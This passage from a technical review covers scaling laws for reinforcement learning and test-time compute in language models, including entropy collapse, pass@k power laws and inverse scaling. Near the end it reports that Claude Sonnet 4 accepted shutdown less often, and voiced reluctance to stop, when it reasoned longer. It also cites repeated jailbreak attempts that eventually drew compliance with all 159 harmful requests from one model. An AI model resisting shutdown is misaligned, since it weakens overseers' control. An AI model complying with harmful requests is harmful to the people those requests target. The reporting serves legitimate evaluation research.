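Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive an equation for the whole course of training. They assume that the average reward is enough to describe the policy's state. Under this assumption, the reward behaves like a weight on a spring in thick oil, with the optimizer's momentum supplying the inertia. It normally creeps towards its resting point, and after a slow start the remaining gap shrinks by a constant fraction per step. If half of the gain remains after 100 steps, about 0.1% remains after 1,000 on their curve, compared with 9% on a sigmoid with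 *B* = 1. Long runs should therefore show which curve fits better.

Their equation fitted the training rewards of three models well, accounting for at least 91% of the variation. It also includes something that the sigmoid lacks, a condition for instability. Training becomes unstable when

*K* × η × *n* > 1 − μ

Here *K* is the strength of the pull towards the resting point, η is the learning rate, *n* is the number of steps between updates to the policy that writes answers, and μ is the momentum. If such a condition worked for language models, researchers could predict which recipes the scaling curves cover, and most of the complaint about selection would disappear. Ghosh and colleagues have confirmed it only in a small artificial problem where their assumption holds exactly. The equation also has no term for answer length, which was the main warning sign in Khatri and colleagues' unstable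 runs.

Some results already conflict with another of the equation's predictions, that sampling more answers per problem reduces the noise but leaves the average path and its asymptote unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues found this to be roughly true when they compared two group sizes, and Khatri and colleagues saw little effect between 8 and 32 answers when the total batch stayed the same. But Cheng and colleagues, who tried 8 to 2,048 answers with a fixed number of problems per batch, found that small groups levelled off lower. Their larger groups also meant larger batches, which may explain the difference, since Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the asymptote. Either explanation conflicts with the equation, which predicts that neither group size nor batch size should change the asymptote.

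## Policy entropy and the ceiling on performance

The sigmoid curves relate a model's pass rate to the compute used to train it. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead relates performance to policy entropy. On the paper's curve, a model's score rises as its entropy falls, and stops rising when the entropy reaches zero.

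### How entropy collapses

When a model's most likely answers are right, reinforcement learning makes them even more likely, so entropy falls and the model explores less. Researchers call this entropy collapse when it happens quickly.

Cui and colleagues observed it in 11 open models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on maths and coding problems, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, the first twelfth of training accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. The first third accounted for more than 90% of both.

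### Two constants and a ceiling

The fitted formula is

*R* = −*a* e^*H* + *b*

where *R* is the score on test problems and *H* is the policy entropy, measured on training prompts. The term e^*H* can be read as an effective number of choices. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, so e^*H* is 2, and a policy that is certain of its next token has an e^*H* of 1. The score therefore falls in a straight line as the effective number of choices grows.

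Entropy cannot go below zero, and at zero the formula gives *R* = *b* − *a*. With invented constants of *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.0, the curve looks like this:

| Entropy (nats) | e^*H* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 60% |

If the formula holds, this model will never score more than 60%, however long the training lasts.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the formula could forecast performance. They fitted its constants for the Qwen2.5 models to the first 36 training steps, about 15% of the run, and predicted performance over the next 200. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. At the final step, the error was 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in coding.

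Those errors are small, but the forecast is easier than it sounds. The formula takes entropy as its input, so using it at step 36 to predict the score at step 100 requires knowing the entropy at step 100. The early data do provide the ceiling, and a run that ends near zero entropy ends near its ceiling. Most of the improvement had probably also happened by step 36, since the average run made its gains early.

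The constants seemed to be properties of the model and its training data. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Both constants also changed smoothly with model size, so developers could in principle estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models in the same family. These results are hard to reconcile with Khatri and colleagues' finding that the asymptote depends on the training recipe. Cui and colleagues did not claim that their law was universal, and noted that other researchers had seen different entropy patterns with other models and data.

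### Why entropy falls

The formula is only a fit, but Cui and colleagues also built on an essay by Jiacai Liu to derive an equation for the change in entropy at each step. A language model gives a raw score to each possible action *a*, which is a token or, in a simpler version, a whole answer. The action's probability π(*a*) is proportional to the exponential of that score.

1. Suppose an update changes the raw scores by small amounts δ(*a*), and let δ̄ be their average, weighted by probability. Then π(*a*) changes by π(*a*)[δ(*a*) − δ̄], so an action gains probability only if its raw score rises by more than the average.
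2. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives a change of −Σ π(*a*)[δ(*a*) − δ̄] ln π(*a*). That is minus the covariance between ln π(*a*) and δ(*a*).
3. Under an idealized algorithm called natural policy gradient, δ(*a*) is the learning rate η times the action's advantage *A*(*a*). The result is

Δ*H* ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(*a*), *A*(*a*))

Ordinary policy gradient multiplies the advantage by π(*a*) as well. Either way, entropy falls when the likely actions tend to be the good ones. (Equations for how traits change in training have a similar covariance in them.)

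If a policy chooses the right one of two actions 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.8. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.2 for the right action and −0.8 for the wrong one. With two actions, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is the product of the probabilities, the difference in log-probability and the difference in advantage, or 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.386 × 1 = 0.222. At a learning rate of 0.1, entropy should therefore fall by 0.022 nats. An exact calculation gives the same fall, from 0.500 to 0.478.

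If the 20% action is the right one, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises to 0.522. It keeps rising until the two actions are equally likely, at 0.69 nats, then falls to zero as the probability of the right action approaches 1. The score is 20% when entropy is 0.50 early in training and 80% when entropy returns to 0.50 later, so the score is not a function of entropy. The covariance equation explains why entropy falls once a model's most likely answers are mostly right, but it doesn't imply the fitted law. Even if training starts at a score of 50%, a curve of the fitted shape that passes through 50% and 100% predicts a score of 68% at an entropy of 0.50, where the true score is 80%.

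### Averages and single tokens

When Cui and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance was large at first, then shrank, but stayed positive throughout. It was also larger for easy problems, where the model's confidence was better justified.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested the covariance estimate at individual token positions and found almost no correlation with the actual change in entropy (between 0 and 0.05 for three models). They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that entropy is the same across all the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy at each position and accounts for clipping, had a correlation of about 0.4. The covariance equation seems to work better for average entropy than for individual tokens, much like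 the gas laws that Simon and colleagues admire, which describe averages over many molecules.

Hao and colleagues sort updates into four types:

| | Token in a right answer | Token in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely token** | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| **Rare token** | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

This explains a trick from DAPO, the GRPO variant, which is to raise the limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one update. That limit mostly affects rare tokens in right answers, so raising it allows more of the updates that increase entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for random rewards and finds the same pattern in ordinary maths training.

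### Attempts to keep entropy up

If a lack of exploration causes the plateau, keeping entropy from collapsing should help. The standard method is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. Cui and colleagues found this method very sensitive to the bonus's weight. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve on the other runs. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady but lowered scores.

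In Qwen2.5-7B's first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but for the top 0.02% of tokens it was 5.65. Cui and colleagues therefore used the covariance equation to design two methods that change the update for very few tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks some high-covariance tokens, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens overall, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance.

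Both methods worked in their experiments. When plain GRPO reached its plateau, entropy was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks by 2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the larger model's score rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more to gain from exploring because it had learned more in pretraining.

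Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, as did Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. The table shows the average maths scores each group reports. They used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

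| Study | Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 |

Jin and colleagues found no gain in average accuracy, while Xu and colleagues found a gain of about 5 points, even though both started from the same model and trained on the same problems. The benefit evidently depends on details of the setup. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov did improve variety, raising pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, from 71.3% to 75.8%.

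The methods can also fail outright. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a Clip-Cov run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. The model's answers had started hitting the length limit, which was also the warning sign in Khatri and colleagues' unstable runs. Verma reports from experience that Clip-Cov slows some collapses without preventing them, and that low entropy was productive in some runs.

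### The same entropy with different scores

If the fitted law held everywhere, score and entropy would always move in opposite directions. A rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises, is a simple test of this. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and found the following correlations between entropy and average accuracy:

| Benchmark | Correlation |
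|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 |
| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.05 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.42 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 |

Only the coding benchmark had a correlation close to −1, and the model's reinforcement learning included no coding problems. When performance was measured by pass@64 instead of average accuracy, the coding correlation weakened to −0.19 and the AMC correlation became +0.59.

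In another experiment, Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising while entropy stayed near that level, and it ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. So a model can improve without losing entropy. But preserving entropy helped little overall, as the average over all five maths benchmarks was only 0.4 points higher. Across the 19 training variants they compared, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a factor of about 60, while average maths scores stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%.

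Many of those variants control entropy in some way, so Cui and colleagues' law does not strictly apply to them. A comparison by Xu and colleagues challenges the law more directly because it involves no entropy control. They ran GRPO once with eight small updates per batch of answers and once with one large update. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats in both runs and was close to zero after some 50 steps. According to the law, the two runs should have had the same score, but one averaged 45.5% and the other 50.1%. (A later table in the paper has the lower scores under the other run's name, apparently by mistake.) A second model showed a similar gap, 44.8% against 50.1%. The learning rates also differed, so it is unclear which change mattered, but neither should move a ceiling that depends only on the model and its data.

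In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy affects performance by training models on rewards decided by a coin flip. An action's advantage is then independent of its probability, so the covariance between them is zero on average, and the covariance equation predicts that entropy will stay constant. Instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell when the algorithm clipped its updates and rose when it did not. The equation leaves out clipping and effects that depend on the square of the learning rate. In a two-action case without clipping, those effects lower entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it otherwise.

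Some models improved even on these random rewards, sometimes while entropy rose and sometimes while it fell. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without clipping went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 in 100 steps, before its training broke down. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on harder problems. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no fixed causal relationship. Developers wouldn't choose to train on random rewards, so this is weak evidence about ordinary runs, but it does count against the idea that every improvement requires a loss of entropy.

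### Confidence without accuracy

Even where entropy is a poor guide to accuracy, it may be related to calibration, or how well a model's confidence tracks whether it is right. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens of its right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, right answers generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, the probabilities were higher for both kinds of answer and the gap between them was smaller, so the model was more confident in its mistakes and its confidence was less useful for identifying them.

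They then varied the entropy bonus. A negative bonus, which speeds up the collapse, made calibration worse than under plain GRPO. A positive bonus improved it, and a larger one improved it further. These are only four settings on one model, but the order is consistent, and because the researchers changed the bonus themselves, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations with accuracy. The effect could matter to someone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

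### Entropy on a schedule

By 2026, researchers were trying to control entropy rather than just slow its fall. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, cite the fitted law as part of their motivation. They make the clipping limits depend on a token's probability. Loosening the upper limit for rare tokens and tightening it for likely ones raises entropy, and a similar change to the lower limit reduces it. They use this to make entropy follow a schedule. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy oscillate within a narrowing band, with a floor at 20% of its starting value. They report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks.

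Xu and colleagues try to cancel out the changes in entropy at every step. For each batch, they estimate the total increase *U* from tokens that raise entropy and the total decrease *D* from tokens that lower it. They then multiply the updates for the first group by 1 + λ and those for the second by 1 − λ, where

λ = (*D* − *U*)/(*D* + *U*)

If *D* is 3 and *U* is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. Balancing the totals this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 52.4%, from 50.1% in the better of the two GRPO runs. Switching to a single update per batch, which left entropy at zero, produced a larger gain.

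### A law and the methods it inspired

The law led to KL-Cov, whose success shows that *b* − *a* is the ceiling only for a particular kind of recipe. With the invented constants from earlier, the curve gives a score of 46% at an entropy of 0.3 nats and never goes above 60%, but an intervention could let a model score 65% at that entropy. Cui and colleagues had restricted the law to training without such interventions, so their results do not contradict it. But a developer who reads *b* − *a* as the limit of what a model can learn might abandon the model too soon.

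The formula is also a little strange as a reason to raise entropy. If it described cause and effect, the best approach would be to reduce entropy to zero as quickly as possible, because the score is highest there. Other researchers have trained models to minimize entropy and reported improvements. Cui and colleagues raised it instead because they thought the curve showed a model using up its capacity to explore. That interpretation comes from general knowledge about reinforcement learning, and the formula would fit the data equally well if the interpretation were wrong.

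A simpler explanation is that entropy and performance both depend on the same updates. Training that reinforces a model's favourite right answers raises its score and concentrates its probabilities, so performance rises as entropy falls until somebody changes one of them separately. This fits Goodhart's law in its original 1970s form, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control.

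Some laws that fail in this way can be repaired by adding a missing variable. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature. It fails when the gas is heated, but a formula that includes temperature still holds. None of these studies provides an equivalent formula, which would give *a* and *b* for any clipping limit, number of updates per batch and strength of KL-Cov. Jin and colleagues' 19 variants had very different entropies but very similar scores, which makes it doubtful that entropy is the right quantity to build such a formula around.

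## Scaling with compute at test time

The laws for reward models, reinforcement learning compute and entropy all describe what happens during training. Developers can also use computation after training, each time the model answers a question, with its parameters frozen. One way is to sample many answers and have a program pick out a correct one. Researchers have found a law for this and can explain most of it. Another way is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. This usually raises accuracy but lowers it on some tasks, and nobody has found a law that carries over from one model or task to another.

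### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of several sets of maths and programming problems. It measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer, which is the average pass@k. On a set of maths problems, the very small open model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

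Several attempts with a cheap model could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. In the same test framework, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly followed

pass@*k* ≈ exp(−*a* · *k*^−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to each model and task. For Pythia-12B on maths problems, later fits gave *a* = 4.11 and *b* = 0.37. With these constants, pass@k is 1.6% for one attempt, 47% for 100 and 87% for 10,000. The formula fitted less well elsewhere, most obviously when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote formal proofs. None of the Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

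### From one problem to many

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, the model has a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. Every further 100 attempts removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure, so the chance of failure declines exponentially.

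(In practice, researchers don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from samples. Suppose that 2 of 10 sampled answers are right. To estimate pass@5, they work out what share of the 252 possible groups of five contains a right answer, which is 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the formula would give 67%, and such estimates are too low on average.)

This makes the fitted power law puzzling, because a power law falls far more slowly than an exponential. The law describes −ln(pass@k), which is close to the share of problems still unsolved once that share is small. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked individual maths problems and found the exponential decline on each, even though the average over the same problems followed a power law.

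The explanation is that some problems are much harder than others. Compare a set in which every problem has a 50% chance of success per attempt with one in which the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average chance is 50% in both sets, but the share of unsolved problems is very different:

| Attempts | All problems at 50% | Chances spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
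| 99 | practically 0 | 1% |
| 999 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

In the evenly spread set, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). The easy problems are solved within the first few attempts, and most of those left after *k* attempts have around a 1/*k* chance or lower of being solved on each attempt. Since 1% of the problems have a chance below 1%, and 0.1% have one below 0.1%, making ten times as many attempts leaves about a tenth as many problems unsolved.

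Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of problems with success chance *p*.

1. The unsolved share after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over all problems, or ∫(1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p*.
2. When *k* is large, only problems with a tiny *p* contribute, and for these (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*kp*).
3. Suppose that *f*(*p*) is close to *C* · *p*^(*b*−1) for small *p*. Substituting *u* = *kp* turns the integral into *C* · Γ(*b*) · *k*^(−*b*), where Γ(*b*) is a constant that depends only on *b*.

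The power law's exponent, *b*, therefore measures how common very hard problems are. An even spread has *b* = 1, so halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts. If *b* is 0.37, it takes 6.5 times as many. They also proved the converse: if −ln(pass@k) follows a power law for large *k*, the density must have this shape near zero.

### What the explanation assumes

Of all the fitted laws for post-trained models, this one has the most complete explanation. It depends on four assumptions:

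- **Independent attempts.** Every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Brown and colleagues ensured this by using the same prompt and settings each time and keeping the attempts separate. An agent that learned from its failed attempts would break the assumption.
- **A reliable checker.** The mathematics works for any checker, but if the checker makes mistakes, the law describes answers that pass rather than answers that are right.
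- **The right spread of difficulty.** The density of problems must behave like *p*^(*b*−1) near zero.
- **No impossible problems.** If the model could never solve 5% of the problems, pass@k would level off at 95%.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption about difficulty, which comes from data. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the success chances on 128 maths problems and found that a suitable distribution fitted them well. But with 10,000 attempts they could learn little about problems with a success chance far below one in 10,000, and those problems determine how the curve continues. The proof also applies only to the far end of the curve, where the model has solved nearly everything. For the smallest Pythia model, the fitted formula gives a pass@k of only 26% after 10,000 attempts, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the range in which researchers fitted the formula.

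Some problems are impossible. One of the school maths problems that Brown and colleagues used had the wrong answer in the answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced that answer in 10,000 attempts, so its score stayed just short of 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues could also explain an exception. When other researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests, the success rate followed a power law for most models but rose much faster for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B had complied with all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise. The exception was already known, but the fitted formula alone could not have explained it.

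The theory also suggests a better way to forecast. Instead of extending the curve, researchers can estimate the spread of difficulty and calculate the exponent from that. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the error roughly tenfold. (Researchers have since used related ideas to forecast rare behaviour.)

Nobody has derived the spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that people design benchmarks to contain a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to write about curves that are power laws. If so, the law partly reflects how people choose problems and which results they write about. A sceptic could add that the derivation doesn't depend on neural networks. It would apply equally well to students who resit an exam until they pass, as long as they learned nothing between attempts. The law is a good example of simple behaviour emerging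 from a messy collection of problems, but it is weak evidence that anyone understands what training does to a model.

The law also predicts only how many problems the model will solve. It would be the same for two models that used entirely different methods but had the same chance of success on every problem.

### Finding the right answer

A model that produces one correct answer in 10,000 is useful only if the correct answer can be identified. When no program can check the answers, two common ways to choose one are majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, and scoring with a learned reward model. Brown and colleagues compared these methods with pass@k. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at each maths problem, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best score from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

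Majority voting stops improving because extra samples don't help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Even automatic checkers can accept faulty solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. If a faulty solution has a 1% chance of passing such a test, 250 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one pass. Removing these problems did not change the results much, but repeated sampling can raise a score through a checker's rare mistakes as well as a model's rare successes.

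### Small models with many attempts

Developers who know that they will sample many answers might want to train a different model in the first place. Chinchilla's scaling law leads to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but it takes no account of the cost of using the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term for the number of attempts:

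*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ

As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *L* is now the average of −ln(pass@k) over the problems in a task. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and sampling *k* attempts takes about 2*Nk* for each token of output, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute.

With both budgets fixed, the formula favours much smaller models trained on much more text. To test this, Roberts and colleagues fitted it to 85 models trained in the usual range, then trained 21 new ones on far more text than the rule calls for. The forecasts for the new models had an average relative error of 2.8%. A second law, which predicts pass@k directly from an estimated spread of difficulty, had an error of 8.4%. Both laws gave forecasts that were somewhat too optimistic. The test did, however,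 involve extrapolating to a different kind of training run, which has not been done with most of the laws for reinforcement learning.

With equal budgets, the best of the new models beat the best conventional ones on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% and one with 455 million reached 27.3%. The smaller model had trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter and had about 27 attempts at each passage, while the larger one had about two.

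That comparison counts a passage as solved if any of the 27 attempts is right. When the task is to predict a missing word, no program could tell a user which attempt is right, so the advantage is real only on tasks that have a checker. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and even the winner scored close to zero on some tasks, including 0.14% on one set of science questions.

The formula's last term is the same for every model, which does not fit well with the Pythia results, where the exponent rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The second law is more realistic in this respect because it lets the spread of difficulty vary between models, but its forecasts were worse.

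The best allocation still favored small models after fine-tuning on examples, though slightly less strongly. Roberts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which changes the spread of success chances and so could change the best allocation.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a plot in which accuracy on a maths competition rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of test-time compute. The compute axis had no numbers, so outsiders could not fit a formula to the curve. Open models soon showed similar curves. The model described in *s1* (2025) solved 57% of the problems in the 2024 AIME maths competition with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. *s1* also notes that the gains from such methods eventually level off, or stop because the model runs out of room for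 more text.

The pass@k derivation relies on independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to a single chain of reasoning, where each step builds on the previous ones. A model can repair an early mistake or spend thousands of tokens elaborating on it. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes that the field still lacks a universal scaling law, because methods work so differently and results depend on the difficulty of the problem, the quality of feedback and the sampling settings.

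The shape of the curve depends on how compute is measured. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, plotted the accuracy of small reasoning models against waiting time and found that the gains flattened out. Earlier work had plotted accuracy against the number of tokens and found a roughly straight line.

The broadest comparison of methods is by Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on three sets of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. For each model, they compared the accuracy of its shorter and longer answers. These are six of the eight:

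| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B (no reasoning training) | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy problems, shorter answers were more accurate for every model. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B did much better with long answers, while R1 did better with short ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, suggesting that GRPO and similar algorithms produce models that cannot sustain long reasoning. That is possible, but R1-32B was trained on R1's answers and still did better with long answers on hard problems, though by only one percentage point.

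The table also doesn't show that R1 would do better if it were made to reason for less time. A model may write a long answer because it is already stuck.

No method of using the extra compute worked best in every case. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, and increasing the number it kept either didn't help or made results worse. With eight partial answers, Qwen3-235B solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 83% for majority voting with a similar amount of compute. In other cases the differences were small, and a single problem changes the score on some of these exams by nearly 7 percentage points.

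Agarwal and colleagues' practical advice is simpler than these results suggest. They recommend majority voting over many answers for every type of model when compute is plentiful. When it is limited, they recommend taking the first answer to finish for some models and sampling a single answer for others. Neither recommendation depends on how hard the problem is. This advice helps developers choose a method, but it doesn't predict how accurate that method will be.

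### When more reasoning makes things worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

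OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractions but did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. For example, one prompt described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant material to such questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

In a more realistic task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, so its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this.

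These experiments show only that accuracy can fall as models reason longer. Gema and colleagues built most of the tasks to provoke failures, and the models, which date from 2025, stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. Still, someone who had fitted a rising curve to standard tests would have predicted the wrong direction on these tasks, and would have needed to know a lot about each model to see why.

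A model's strategy can vary between attempts at the same problem, most clearly on logic puzzles. Gema and colleagues let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each puzzle and ranked them by length. In the shortest answers, the models tended to work through the clues systematically. In the longest, they tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting deductions they had already made, and these answers were less often right. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, the pattern was less consistent, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again. A curve of average accuracy can describe these results, but it doesn't predict which strategy a model will use on its next attempt.

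Longer reasoning sometimes changed what models said about themselves. One set of multiple-choice questions asked, for instance, how the model felt about a plan to unplug it in favour of a better assistant. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. With no reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any such preference. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop but doubted whether the feeling was real.

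This is limited evidence about what Sonnet 4 would do, because the model was choosing between two written options and faced no real shutdown. Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of safety questions and focused on this one because its trend was clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. Still, the same increase in reasoning moved two models in opposite directions, and a tester who measured Sonnet 4 only at short reasoning lengths would have overestimated how often it accepts being turned off when it reasons for longer.

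## Do the fitted curves hold beyond the runs they were fitted to?

Two disputed questions are whether the curves can forecast anything and whether they hold when the setup changes. Researchers have extrapolated most of the four laws beyond the fitted data, but usually over short ranges and with the same model and recipe. Some recent studies attempt harder forecasts, such as predicting a large model's progress from that of smaller models.

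### How far the forecasts went

| Law | What stayed fixed | How far the forecast went | Fixed in advance? | What to refit for a new setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n overoptimization | Policy, prompts, gold reward model | 1,000 to 60,000 samples (1.3 times in *d*) | Yes | α and β |
| Sigmoid for reinforcement learning compute | Model, data, recipe | 2 to 2.8 times the compute | Partly | *A*, *B* and *C*_mid |
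| Entropy and performance | Model, data, no entropy control | 36 training steps to about 236 | Not reported | *a* and *b* |
| Pass@k | Model, problems, sampling settings | Artificial data only | Not reported | *a* and *b* |

Gao and colleagues made the only clear advance prediction of the four. It covers a short range in *d* but can still be a real test. With the invented constants from earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula predicts that the gold reward will fall from 1.25 at 1,000 samples to 1.16 at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula, adjusted to give the same gold rewards at 10 and 1,000 samples, predicts a rise to 1.34 instead. An experiment of this size can easily detect the difference.

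The sigmoid is rated "partly" because Khatri and colleagues report making their forecasts before they extended the runs, but published them only with the results. The entropy law's forecasts require the later entropy as an input, so its range is less impressive than it looks.

Other forecasts have extrapolated much further, to at least 10,000 times the compute for GPT-4's pretraining loss and 100 times for Zheng and colleagues' game-playing agents. None of the four laws in the table has passed a test of an extrapolation that large.

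### Why early data can leave the ceiling open

A longer range is harder for the sigmoid because early measurements contain little information about the asymptote. When compute *C* is well below *C*_mid, the formula reduces to

gain ≈ (*A* − *R*₀) · (*C*/*C*_mid)^*B*

The data can then determine *B* and the combination (*A* − *R*₀)/*C*_mid^*B*, but not *A* and *C*_mid separately. A curve with a high ceiling *A* and a large *C*_mid can fit the data as well as one with a lower ceiling and a smaller *C*_mid.

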